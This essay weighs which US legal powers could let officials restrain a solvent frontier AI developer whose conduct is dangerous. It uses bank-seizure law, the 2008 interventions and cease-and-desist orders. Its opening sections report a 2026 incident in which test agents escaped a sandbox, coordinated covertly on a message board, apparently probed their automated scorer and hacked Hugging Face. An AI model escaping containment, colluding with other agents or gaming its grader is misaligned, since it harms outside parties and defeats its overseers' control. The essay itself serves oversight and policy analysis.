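# Intervening in a Solvent AI Developer Whose Conduct Is Dangerous

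## Why a solvent developer is a different problem

When a government intervenes in a private company, officials take over some decisions that managers would otherwise make, such as whether to continue an activity, who may run the firm, or how fast it may grow. In the best-known recent American interventions, during the 2008 financial crisis, the government gained control over large firms mostly because they needed its money. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can endanger outsiders while it has ample funds and needs no government help. Officials then need legal powers that do not depend on a bailout. American law gives them such powers over banks and nuclear reactors, but legislators did not write those powers with AI in mind.

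### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models at full strength. The models worked as agents (programs that take many steps towards a goal on their own) inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. From 8 July, agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

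Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. The researchers think the agents were mainly seeking information on how the test's automated scorer worked, often because OpenAI had unknowingly set them impossible tasks.

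The conduct of the people matters more to the question of intervention. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it knew of and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again. It connected the Hugging Face intrusion with its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks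 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Nearly all of that chronology comes from OpenAI. The company set the dates that the METR team could examine, excluded its own investigation process from their review and had the right to redact non-public information, although METR reports no important redactions beyond those it flagged. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing and put growth before safety. OpenAI replies, in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

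### Solvent, profitable and liquid

OpenAI had plenty of money that July, having raised $122bn from investors in March (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*), but it was also losing money fast. Three terms that people often use loosely have distinct meanings here. A firm is *solvent* if it can pay its debts as they fall due and owns more than it owes. It is *profitable* if its revenue over some period exceeds its costs. It is *liquid* if it has enough cash, or assets it can sell quickly, to pay its upcoming bills. A property company with valuable buildings, good rents and an empty bank account is profitable but illiquid. OpenAI in 2026 was close to the reverse, with a great deal of cash and no profit.

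Only the 2025 figures are audited. Zitron (2026) published them first, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. The net loss was about $38.5bn, but Jacobs explains that much of it was a one-time accounting adjustment after OpenAI became a for-profit company, so the operating loss is the better guide. The only figures for 2026 come from what OpenAI told investors or what unnamed people told reporters. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* draws on investor documents. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) relays forecasts of cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in. The cash balance has the most indirect source, because Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) takes it from The Information,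 a business news site.

| Item | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.07bn | Audited | Jacobs |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.92bn | Audited | Jacobs |
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $10bn | Unaudited | Jin |
| Operating loss, third quarter 2026 | $10.9bn (about $13.5bn with stock-based pay) | Unaudited | Jin; Dina |
| Cash, end of September 2026 | Over $100bn | Unaudited | Fakti.bg |
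| Revenue and cash burn, 2026 | $35bn and $45bn | Forecast | Dina |
| Revenue and cash burn, 2027 | $105bn and $40bn | Forecast | Dina |

The unaudited numbers deserve some suspicion. In February OpenAI forecast that it would burn about $25bn in 2026, but by December the forecast was $45bn. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the roughly $50bn in annualised revenue OpenAI reported in October was $20bn less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. The table also doesn't show what OpenAI owes, so its solvency is an inference, though a fairly safe one for a company with $100bn in cash that investors value at more than $1 trillion.

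At $40bn to $45bn a year, $100bn would last a little over two years. But Dina also reports a July presentation in which OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278bn from 2026 to 2030, nearly three times the cash it held in September. OpenAI would need outside money to cover the difference. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company has capital because investors keep supplying it. By the end of the year they were supplying it less readily. OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30bn to $20bn and had raised only about $15bn, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026).

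A developer may be solvent only as long as investors keep funding it. If they stopped, a government with money to offer would regain something like the leverage it had in 2008. That leverage would be poorly suited to safety, because when it came would depend on what investors think of AI revenue, which has little to do with whether agents are escaping from a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months after the largest private fundraising on record. The government looks even further from having such leverage over Anthropic, the rival developer, which reported an operating loss of $567m on $17bn of revenue in the third quarter and then raised more than $100bn when it listed its shares in November.

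### Three kinds of danger

Dangerous conduct by a developer is training, testing, storing or releasing a model in a way that creates a serious risk of grave harm to people outside the firm, whether or not harm has occurred. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold for grave harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm caused in certain ways, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

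Both the risk and the right remedy depend on what the model can do and how carefully the firm handles it. These two factors vary separately.

A dangerous model is easiest to manage when the firm that holds it is careful. The firm isolates the model, monitors it and stops work when it sees warning signs. Officials have no reason to replace the managers, but they do have reason to inspect the firm, since it could become less careful, and to set conditions on who may use the model and how the firm protects it from theft.

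When a careless firm's models are still weak, the problem is the firm's habits. Little can go badly wrong in the near term, so there is time for a hearing, an order to repair the controls, and perhaps a limit on training stronger models until the repairs are done. If the same executives keep ignoring the order, it becomes reasonable to discuss removing them.

When a careless firm has a dangerous model, officials don't have time to argue about fault before they stop the activity. An order to write better procedures within 90 days would be useless if the model can do its damage in three days.

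The July incident is closest to this last description. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, and staff let a run continue after an alert had exposed what it was doing. One bad month does not show that a firm is habitually careless, and OpenAI did eventually shut the model down. Still, the incident shows how easily a firm can move from weak models to dangerous ones without an obvious marker. OpenAI described the prototype that drove the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold to customers. The prototype differed in being trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so an official who watched only that measure would have missed this difference.

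### Why fines may not be enough

The usual response to harmful conduct by a rich company is to fine it. For a firm that weighs costs against benefits, a fine deters only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the firm will have to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what the firm gains from the conduct. A firm that expects to pay one time in four will give up the conduct only if the penalty is more than four times the gain.

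Under SB 53 the maximum *F* is $1m per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. OpenAI expects revenue of $35bn in 2026, which is about $1m every fifteen minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15m, whichever is higher. On turnover of $35bn, the maximum would be $1.05bn, or eleven days' revenue.

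*G* is harder to estimate, but research spending gives a rough idea of what it costs to stop. OpenAI spent $19.18bn on research and development in 2025, by Jacobs' figures. Suppose a safety problem calls for a two-week halt to a tenth of that work, and the firm must keep paying for the idle chips and staff. Skipping the halt would save it about $74m. A single SB 53 penalty is 1/74 of that, too small to deter the firm even if it were certain to pay. The European maximum would deter the firm if it put its chance of paying above 7%, which seems achievable for a regulator. If the halt had to cover all research, the saving would rise to about $736m and the required probability to 70%. And if the Commission had to use the audited 2025 revenue of $13.07bn, its maximum would be $392m, too little to deter the firm even if it were sure to pay.

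These estimates leave out what developers probably care about most, their position against competitors. In November Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market value about $150bn above OpenAI's latest valuation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. If cutting a corner gave OpenAI a 1% chance of closing that gap, that chance would be worth $1.5bn to its shareholders, more than the maximum European fine based on 2026 revenue.

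However, companies also obey the law because their managers think they should, and a penalty can bring lawsuits, lost customers and resignations that cost more than the fine. Fines under SB 53 might also add up, since its penalty section has no rule for counting violations. A legislature that found the sums too small could raise them, so the arithmetic is an argument against the present maximums rather than against fines in general.

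Higher maximum fines would still leave two problems. First, fines influence deliberate choices, but some of the worst decisions in July came from ignorance. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board when they let testing resume. The threat of a larger fine might have made them look harder beforehand, but it could not have given them the understanding they lacked that week. Second, SB 53 penalises a narrower set of failings than dangerous conduct, mainly false statements, missing documents or incident reports, and breaches of the developer's own safety framework.

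Fines also cannot undo irreversible harms, such as deaths or the theft of a model that has since been copied by many people. And because a firm cannot pay more than it owns, the penalty stops growing once it reaches that limit, however much worse the catastrophe is. A government therefore needs some way to act before such harms happen.

### Four powers to compare

Four powers in American law let officials act in advance. A bank supervisor, an agency with continuing authority to inspect banks and correct their conduct, can issue a cease-and-desist order to make a bank stop an unsafe practice and, where needed, repair its effects. It can also issue a removal and prohibition order, which takes a person out of a bank and bars them from the industry. Prompt corrective action requires the supervisor to impose set restrictions on a bank as the bank's capital falls below set levels. The Nuclear Regulatory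 Commission can issue a shutdown order to make a company stop operating a reactor, if necessary at once and with the hearing held afterwards.

The same questions apply to each: what fact or finding triggers the power, who decides, how fast it acts, what exactly it stops, and how it ends.

OpenAI answered all of these questions for itself in July 2026. The triggers were alerts from its own monitoring tools, and its own on-call staff decided on 27 June that the run could continue. The full stop came four weeks later, on 25 July. OpenAI first stopped one compromised service, then the ExploitGym test, and then a whole family of models. It also decides when the restrictions end, one workload at a time.

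## Whether the 2008 powers work only on failing firms

None of the main powers US officials used on companies in 2008 required them to find that a company was insolvent. Most of the companies officials gained control of needed money they could not raise elsewhere, which can happen to a firm that still owns more than it owes. A few cases do not fit this account well, because some banks took government money they said they did not want.

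### What the law required

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made its emergency loans under section 13(3), which Congress added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, Fed officials worried at the time that some creditworthy borrowers could not get loans to keep their businesses afloat. The section allowed loans to any individual, partnership or corporation in "unusual and exigent circumstances", if the borrower gave satisfactory security (Sastry 2018). The Fed also needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. The security requirement, if anything, favoured firms that still had valuable assets to pledge.

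Congress tightened section 13(3) in 2010. The section now bars loans to insolvent borrowers, but a borrower counts as insolvent when it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, not when its debts exceed its assets. The Federal Reserve must also lend through a programme that is open to a broad group of borrowers and that the Treasury Secretary has approved in advance. A programme set up to save one company from bankruptcy does not qualify. If investors abandoned a single AI developer, the Federal Reserve could not use section 13(3) to rescue it and set terms in return.

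The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress created in October 2008, gave the Treasury up to $700bn to buy troubled assets from financial institutions. The definition of a troubled asset included any financial instrument whose purchase the Treasury Secretary judged necessary for the stability of financial markets. The Treasury used that clause to buy newly issued shares in banks, through a programme it described as being for healthy banks. The Treasury's authority to make new purchases ended in October 2010.

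The third tool was conservatorship, in which the government takes control of a firm to run it. Officials used it in September 2008 on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that Congress chartered to buy and guarantee home loans. The U.S. Code lists insolvency as one ground for such a takeover, but an "unsafe or unsound condition to transact business" is enough on its own.

| Power | What officials had to find | Did the firm have to be insolvent? |
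|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) loan in 2008 | Unusual and exigent circumstances, and a borrower unable to get adequate credit elsewhere | No |
| Section 13(3) loan since 2010 | The same, within a broad programme approved by the Treasury Secretary | No, and insolvent borrowers are ineligible |
| TARP share purchase | That the purchase was necessary for financial market stability | No |
| Conservatorship of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | Any one of several grounds, including insolvency, unsafe condition and the board's consent | No |

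### Money in exchange for control

Section 13(3) is a power to lend and TARP was a power to buy, and neither allowed officials to give a company orders. Officials gained control by bargaining with firms that needed money. The government offered it on conditions, and the firms accepted because the alternative was worse.

The rescue of American International Group (AIG), an insurer, is the clearest example of the bargain. AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities, and as those securities fell in value, the firms demanded cash that AIG did not have. According to Quimbee's *Starr International Co. v. United States*, officials concluded that AIG would go bankrupt by 16 September 2008 unless it received a huge amount of cash. That day they offered to lend it $85bn at 12% interest in return for a 79.9% stake, and AIG's board approved. Officials also insisted on a new chief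 executive. The government eventually made a $22.7bn profit.

The bargain worked even though the government may not have had the legal power to demand the shares. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued. In *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA*, Wheeler (2015) held that the Federal Reserve Act did not authorise the government to take the equity, even though AIG's board had agreed to the terms. But he awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. The appeals court, in an opinion by Prost (2017) nearly nine years after AIG gave up the stake, did not decide whether taking it was lawful. It ruled that any such claim belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders, according to Justia's summary, *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017).

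General Motors made a similar bargain over its chief executive. The company had lost about $31bn in 2008, and its liabilities exceeded its assets by more than $80bn, so it was insolvent on paper as well as short of cash. After the Senate blocked a separate rescue bill, President Bush lent GM $13.4bn from TARP in December 2008, on condition that it produce a credible plan to become viable. In March 2009 President Obama's car industry task force rejected the plan. Its leader, Steven Rattner, asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to step aside, and he did. No statute allowed the government to dismiss the head of a car company, but GM had asked for up to $16.6bn more and would probably have run out of cash within weeks without it.

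We can write the firm's side of the AIG bargain as a simple inequality. After giving up 79.9% of the company, the existing shareholders keep 20.1%. They gain from accepting if

0.201 × *V*₁ > *V*₀

where *V*₁ is the value of the company with the government's money and *V*₀ is its value without. The money has to make the company about five times as valuable as it would otherwise be. AIG met that test easily, since *V*₀ was close to zero. A developer that investors value at $1 trillion would meet it only if government money made it worth about $5 trillion.

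If a firm doesn't need money, officials can still offer it money with conditions, but the firm has no reason to accept. Asking for less doesn't help much. Even if officials wanted only a say over which models a developer trains, the developer could get money from investors without that condition. The government would need to offer or withhold something else the firm wanted, such as a licence or a contract.

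### Banks that said they did not need the money

On 13 October 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and asked them to sell the government $125bn of shares. The amounts ranged from $2bn for State Street to $25bn each for Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected that his bank did not need the money, but all nine signed the same day.

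Officials wanted every bank to take part so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak. The Treasury's talking points for the meeting, which the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained in 2009, warned that if a bank found the capital unappealing, its regulator would require it anyway. Kovacevich has said that Paulson made this threat to him directly. The threat was credible because American bank regulators can order an individual bank to hold more capital. This is nearly the reverse of what happened at AIG, since officials already had authority over the banks and used it to make them take money.

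However, some of the nine did need help. The inspector general for TARP reported in October 2009 that officials had been worried about some of the banks they were publicly calling healthy. Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20bn within about three months. The talking points also tied the share purchases to a federal guarantee of banks' new debt, which even a strong bank might want when lenders were frightened. The government got little control for its $125bn. It bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and ordinarily carry no vote, and it put some limits on executive pay. The banks might have fought harder if it had demanded a 79.9% stake.

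The dispute over Bank of America came closer to a threat to take control. The bank had agreed in September 2008 to buy Merrill Lynch, an investment bank. By mid-December Merrill's losses were growing so fast that Bank of America's chief executive, Ken Lewis, considered using a clause in the contract to pull out. Lewis testified to the New York Attorney General's office that Paulson told him the government would remove the bank's board and management if it pulled out. Paulson confirmed to Congress in July 2009 that he had told Lewis the Fed could remove them. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, denied making any such threat himself. The purchase went ahead on 1 January 2009.

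Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, described Bernanke's position slightly differently in a December 2008 email. He wrote that Bernanke intended to make clear that if Bank of America pulled out of the purchase and then needed assistance, its management would have to go. In Lacker's account the threat depended on the bank needing money later, while in Paulson's it rested on the Fed's existing powers as a supervisor. Both accounts could be true, because officials seldom separate their sources of leverage in a telephone call. The bank did need help, and two weeks after the purchase the government announced the extra $20bn and a guarantee against losses on a large pool of assets.

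So officials did rely on existing supervisory powers, at least as threats. But they never issued an order against Wells Fargo or Bank of America, so no court ruled on whether they could have carried out the threats. Bank regulators can remove executives for serious misconduct, but it is far from obvious that backing out of a bad purchase would have counted. The threats worked partly because a bank is supervised by its regulator for years and rarely wants to test the limits of the regulator's legal authority. No American agency has such continuing authority over AI developers.

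### The condition of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

On 22 August 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which it regulated, that they had met their legal capital requirements at the end of June. Two weeks later it took control of both companies. The agency's director, James Lockhart, cited their mounting losses and their inability to raise money from investors. The Treasury promised each company up to $100bn and took the right to buy 79.9% of its shares.

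Both boards consented, which is a legal ground for conservatorship, but they did so under pressure, because Paulson and Lockhart had made clear that the agency would act without their consent. The statute also protects directors who agree in good faith from shareholder lawsuits. A director who resisted would have had to fight the regulator in court over a company that might soon be unable to borrow.

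People still argue about whether the companies were insolvent. By 2012 they had drawn about $187bn from the Treasury, which seems inconsistent with their being healthy. Some shareholders reply that much of this covered write-downs (reductions in the recorded value of assets) that the conservator had approved and that later proved too pessimistic. Fannie Mae reversed about $50bn of them in 2013. But reversing a loss after house prices have recovered doesn't show that recording it in 2008 was unreasonable.

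The statute did not make solvency a defence, so the dispute matters less for intervention. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the clearest case from 2008 of officials having the legal power to take over a company against its will. Officials had that power because Congress had chartered both companies, given them a dedicated regulator and, in July 2008, set out the grounds on which that regulator could seize them.

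### Grounds for seizing a bank

The law on ordinary banks is older and more detailed. Paragraph (c)(5) of the U.S. Code's *§ 1821. Insurance Funds* lists thirteen grounds for appointing a conservator, who runs the bank, or a receiver, who winds it up. Five concern the bank's finances, such as having fewer assets than obligations. Two more are the consent of the bank's board or owners and the loss of deposit insurance. The other six wholly or partly concern the bank's conduct.

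| Ground | What the bank has done | Must its finances be at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| (B) | Broken the law or followed an unsafe or unsound practice, and so lost a substantial amount of assets or earnings | Yes |
| (C) | Got into an unsafe or unsound condition to do business | In practice, usually |
| (D) | Wilfully violated a final cease-and-desist order | No |
| (E) | Hidden its books, records or assets, or refused an inspection | No |
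| (H) | Broken the law, or followed a practice or got into a condition that is unsafe or unsound, in a way likely to weaken the bank or seriously harm its depositors or the insurance fund | Yes |
| (M) | Been convicted of money laundering or certain related crimes | No |

A supervisor can therefore seize a rich and profitable bank for defying an order, hiding records or committing one of these crimes. These three grounds would also be the easiest to rewrite for an AI developer, because none depends on what a bank is. A law could allow a takeover if a developer wilfully broke a final safety order or refused to let inspectors see its test records. Grounds (B), (C) and (H) would need much more rewriting. In banking law an unsafe practice is roughly one that creates an abnormal risk of loss to the bank, its depositors or the fund that insures them. A similar test for AI developers could miss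 an escaped model that attacks a hospital, because the attack might cost the developer very little.

Regulators can also seize a bank quickly. Under OpenJurist's *12 USC 203*, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, may appoint a conservator for one without prior notice or a hearing. The bank then has 20 days to challenge the appointment in court.

### Franklin Savings

The best-known test of these powers on a firm that claimed to be solvent involved Franklin Savings Association, a savings and loan association (or thrift) founded in Ottawa, Kansas, in 1889. It made ordinary home loans for most of its history. According to *Franklin Savings Association v. Director, Office of Thrift Supervision* (Brorby, 1991), it changed course in 1981, and over the next eight years its deposits grew from $200m to over $11bn. By then, over 70% of its deposits came through brokers, who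 move their clients' money to wherever interest rates are highest, and about 40% of its assets were in securities that the regulator considered high-risk. Franklin kept growing after the regulator ordered it to stop.

On 15 February 1990 the Director of the Office of Thrift Supervision put Franklin into conservatorship. He found that it was in an unsafe and unsound condition, that losses were likely to use up its capital, and that its practices were likely to make it insolvent or weaken it.

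Franklin and the Director disagreed about whether it was solvent. Franklin reported $380m of capital and said it needed $274m. The Director thought it should write off $472m, which would have left it with capital of minus $92m, though his most optimistic estimate still valued Franklin at $70m. The trial judge heard 25 live witnesses over 18 days and preferred Franklin's experts. He told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the thrift had apparently never fallen below federal capital requirements, and he ordered the Director to remove the conservator.

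The appeals court reversed the judge's decision. It held that he should have asked whether a reasonable person with the information the Director had at the time could have reached the same decision, instead of holding what was in effect a new trial. Where experts disagreed, the Director could choose between them. The court added that any one of the Director's three grounds would have been enough, and that Franklin had no right to a hearing beforehand because it could sue afterwards. *Creating a Due Process Dragon*, a law-journal note, counts the reading of the clause on court review among the mistakes made in the rush to resolve the savings and loan crisis.

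The government took an even firmer line on solvency in 2005, when it opposed Franklin's claim for compensation in the Supreme Court. In *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States*, Clement, Schiffer and colleagues called the thrift's assertions of solvency "irrelevant" because the Director had seized it for being run in an unsafe and unsound manner. They also acknowledged that a capital shortfall had appeared only once the conservator wrote down Franklin's assets on the regulator's instructions, with the changes backdated to the month before the seizure. A conservator's accounting can thus produce the insolvency that officials did not need to prove before the seizure. The regulator moved Franklin into receivership in 1992. A federal jury later cleared its former chairman in a $100m negligence case, according to American Banker's *Capital Briefs*, but negligence is a different question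 from whether the Director's judgment was reasonable.

Franklin is good authority that the government can take over a bank without first proving it insolvent. It gives less support for taking over an AI developer on the ground that its models are dangerous. Every reason the Director gave was ultimately about the risk of losing depositors' money, which federal insurance would have had to replace. The court also deferred to him partly because both sides accepted the basic data, which came from regular reports and examinations, and disagreed only about how to interpret it. With an AI developer, officials might have to argue about the facts as well, and in July 2026 they would have depended on OpenAI for nearly all of them.

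### What a conservator would need to run an AI developer

A new law could copy the grounds for seizing a bank, but the government might then owe a large sum, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property that it takes. Clement and colleagues argue that Franklin's owners were owed nothing because they had bought into an insured thrift knowing that the law allowed officials to seize it. They contrast this with wartime seizures of a railway, a laundry and other businesses, whose owners had not given up their rights in this way and could claim compensation. A developer founded before any law allowed its seizure looks more like the wartime businesses. Congress could try to fix this by making the possibility of seizure a condition of something developers want, such as a licence or protection from lawsuits, but it would again face the difficulty of finding something the firm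 needs.

A bank conservator takes over the legal powers of the directors, officers and shareholders. A conservator at an AI developer would also have to secure the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), find every copy, and get control of the passwords and accounts used to start and stop training runs. Much of the computing equipment would belong to cloud companies, which would need a legal duty to obey the conservator. Otherwise an employee who still had access could copy the weights in the hours between the order and the change of passwords.

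It would also be hard to find people qualified to run a seized developer. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which ran Franklin, was set up to handle hundreds of failed thrifts, and a competent banker can learn the business of another bank. Very few people outside the leading developers know how to run a frontier training programme, and most of those work for rivals. The METR and Redwood researchers needed six days just to study how the agents in one incident had behaved. A conservator would therefore depend on the existing staff, including some of those whose decisions led to the seizure. Their resignation could leave nobody who knew how to make the system safe, a risk that resignations at a seized bank do not usually create.

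A developer in conservatorship would run short of cash sooner than its solvency suggests. The estimate that OpenAI's cash would last about two years assumes rapidly growing sales. If a conservator withdrew a dangerous model, the firm would lose the revenue from it but still have to pay for chips and data centres. Investors would be unlikely to put more money into a company that the government was running, so conservatorship could leave a solvent developer needing a bailout.

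Finally, a conservator needs to know when to return control of the company. With a bank, the aim is to restore its capital or find a buyer. Even so, the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in place more than fifteen years after they began. An AI developer has no equivalent of a capital ratio to show when it would be safe to hand back, and the likeliest buyers would be its competitors, who might run it no more carefully. Meanwhile, the government would control one of the most capable AI systems in the world and would have its own temptations to use it. If the immediate danger is a particular model or test, an order to stop that activity would work faster and would not require officials to run the company.

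## Bank cease-and-desist orders and caps on growth

American bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity without taking over the bank, a power Congress gave them in 1966. Before then, a supervisor who found a firm behaving badly could cancel its deposit insurance or, if it was a savings and loan association, seize it. Either step could put the firm out of business, so supervisors hardly ever used them. A Senate report of the time described these remedies as too drastic for many cases and too cumbersome to fix anything promptly.

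Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818) gives federal banking agencies the power to issue cease-and-desist orders. An agency may act against even a financially healthy bank if the bank has broken a law, a rule or a written agreement with the agency, or has engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice". The agency may also act if it has reasonable cause to believe that the bank is about to do any of these things.

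### What counts as unsafe or unsound

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". Courts usually start from a memorandum by John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loan associations. Members of Congress put it in the record during the 1966 debates. Horne described such a practice as any act or failure to act that is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that could, if continued, bring abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. His examples were of ordinary bad management, such as paying excessive dividends, ignoring whether borrowers could repay and keeping too little cash.

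Horne's test can be met before any harm has happened, which makes it attractive as a model for AI. But it protects only the bank, its owners and its insurers, and does not mention customers or the wider public.

This omission mattered in a dispute over interest charged by Gulf Federal, a savings association in Louisiana. Gulf Federal had promised more than 400 borrowers that it would calculate interest on a 365-day year, but it used a 360-day year, which turned a rate of 8% into about 8.11%. The Bank Board ordered it to repay the difference. In *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board*, Clark (1981) threw out the order. He held that an unsafe practice must have a "reasonably direct effect on an association's financial soundness", and refunds this small did not threaten Gulf Federal. The Board had also argued that the public might lose confidence in the association.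 Clark replied that if officials could act whenever the public might think a contract unfair, they could supervise everything the association did.

The Comptroller of the Currency later rejected this reading in *Final Decision Terminating Enforcement Action* (Curry, 2014). Staff had accused Patrick Adams, the former chief executive of T Bank in Dallas, of letting merchants deposit cheques drawn on other people's accounts without properly checking the merchants. Curry's best argument was that it would be odd for a cease-and-desist order to require a threat to the bank's survival when a ban from banking, a much harsher measure, does not. To ban someone, an agency must show misconduct, culpability and some harmful effect, but a probable financial loss to the bank is enough of an effect. He also pointed out that Congress had since allowed agencies to order restitution, including when a bank was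 unjustly enriched, so it must have expected orders against practices that make a bank richer.

By Curry's count, three federal appeals courts followed Horne, while three others had discussed a narrower test without deciding a case on it. The Third and Fifth Circuits had adopted the narrower test, and the D.C. Circuit had used several versions. Curry thought he could disregard *Gulf Federal* because courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, so his structural argument now has to persuade judges on its merits.

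His agency has since abandoned his position. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to narrow the term. They published the final rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September, and it took effect on 2 November.

| | Horne, 1966 | *Gulf Federal*, 1981 | Agency rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable must the harm be? | Possible, if the practice continues | The effect must be "reasonably direct" | Likely, if the practice continues, or already done |
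| What kind of harm? | Abnormal risk, loss or damage | Harm to financial soundness | Material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund |
| Who must be at risk? | The institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds | The institution | The institution or the insurance fund |

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal. Some critics said that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often act too late, and that the word "likely" rules out action on improbable but very severe risks. Another pointed out that a large bank can cause serious trouble for others with little harm to itself. Sufranski argued that the narrower definition was contrary to law. The agencies kept "likely" and replied that risk to the wider financial system was separate from a bank's own safety. They dropped their plan to apply the definition to individuals as well,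 because one reckless banker can rarely do material harm to a huge bank, and so might escape any penalty and repeat the conduct at a smaller one.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Breaking the law remains a separate ground for an order. If a bank's practice is legal and profitable but harms outsiders, however, federal supervisors now have less power over it than they had under Horne's definition, which already gave outsiders little protection.

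### From charges to an order

To get a contested order, the agency serves a notice of charges that states the facts and sets a hearing 30 to 60 days later. A bank that does not appear counts as having consented. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, and the agency makes the final decision within 90 days after the case is submitted to it. The order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it. It can require the bank to stop the practice and correct its effects, and the statute expressly allows the agency to "restrict the growth of the institution" or make it sell assets or hire qualified staff.

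The bank has 30 days to ask an appeals court to review the order, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it. If the bank disobeys, the agency can ask a district court to enforce the order and can charge a penalty for every day of the violation. The statute sets the ordinary maximum at $5,000 a day. The maximum for a bank's worst knowing violations is $1m a day or 1% of its assets, whichever is less. Officials adjust these amounts for inflation.

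A contested order takes at least 60 days to bind the bank, even if the hearing lasts one day and the decision is immediate. Real cases take far longer. The Comptroller's staff charged Adams in September 2011, and the judge recommended dismissal in November 2012. In 2014, Comptroller Curry rejected the judge's legal reasoning but closed the case without issuing an order, rather than prolong it. By comparison, OpenAI's agents escaped again eleven days after the alert of 27 June 2026.

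In an emergency, section 1818(c) lets the agency issue a temporary cease-and-desist order, which binds the bank as soon as it is served. The agency must serve a notice of charges before or with the order. It must also find that, before the case ends, the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, significantly reduce its assets or earnings, weaken its condition or otherwise harm its depositors. Once served, the bank has ten days to ask a district court to suspend the order. Congress wrote the immediate effect and the ten-day limit into the 1966 Act. Unless a court intervenes, the order lasts until the agency drops the charges or a final order replaces it.

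The agency can issue a separate kind of temporary order when a bank's books are so incomplete that normal supervision can't establish its financial condition. It can order the bank to restore the books and to stop whatever made them unreliable, without having to show that the bank is losing money.

### Why most banks sign

Agencies rarely need this procedure because most banks accept a consent order. The order takes effect on the agreed date, and the bank gives up its right to court review.

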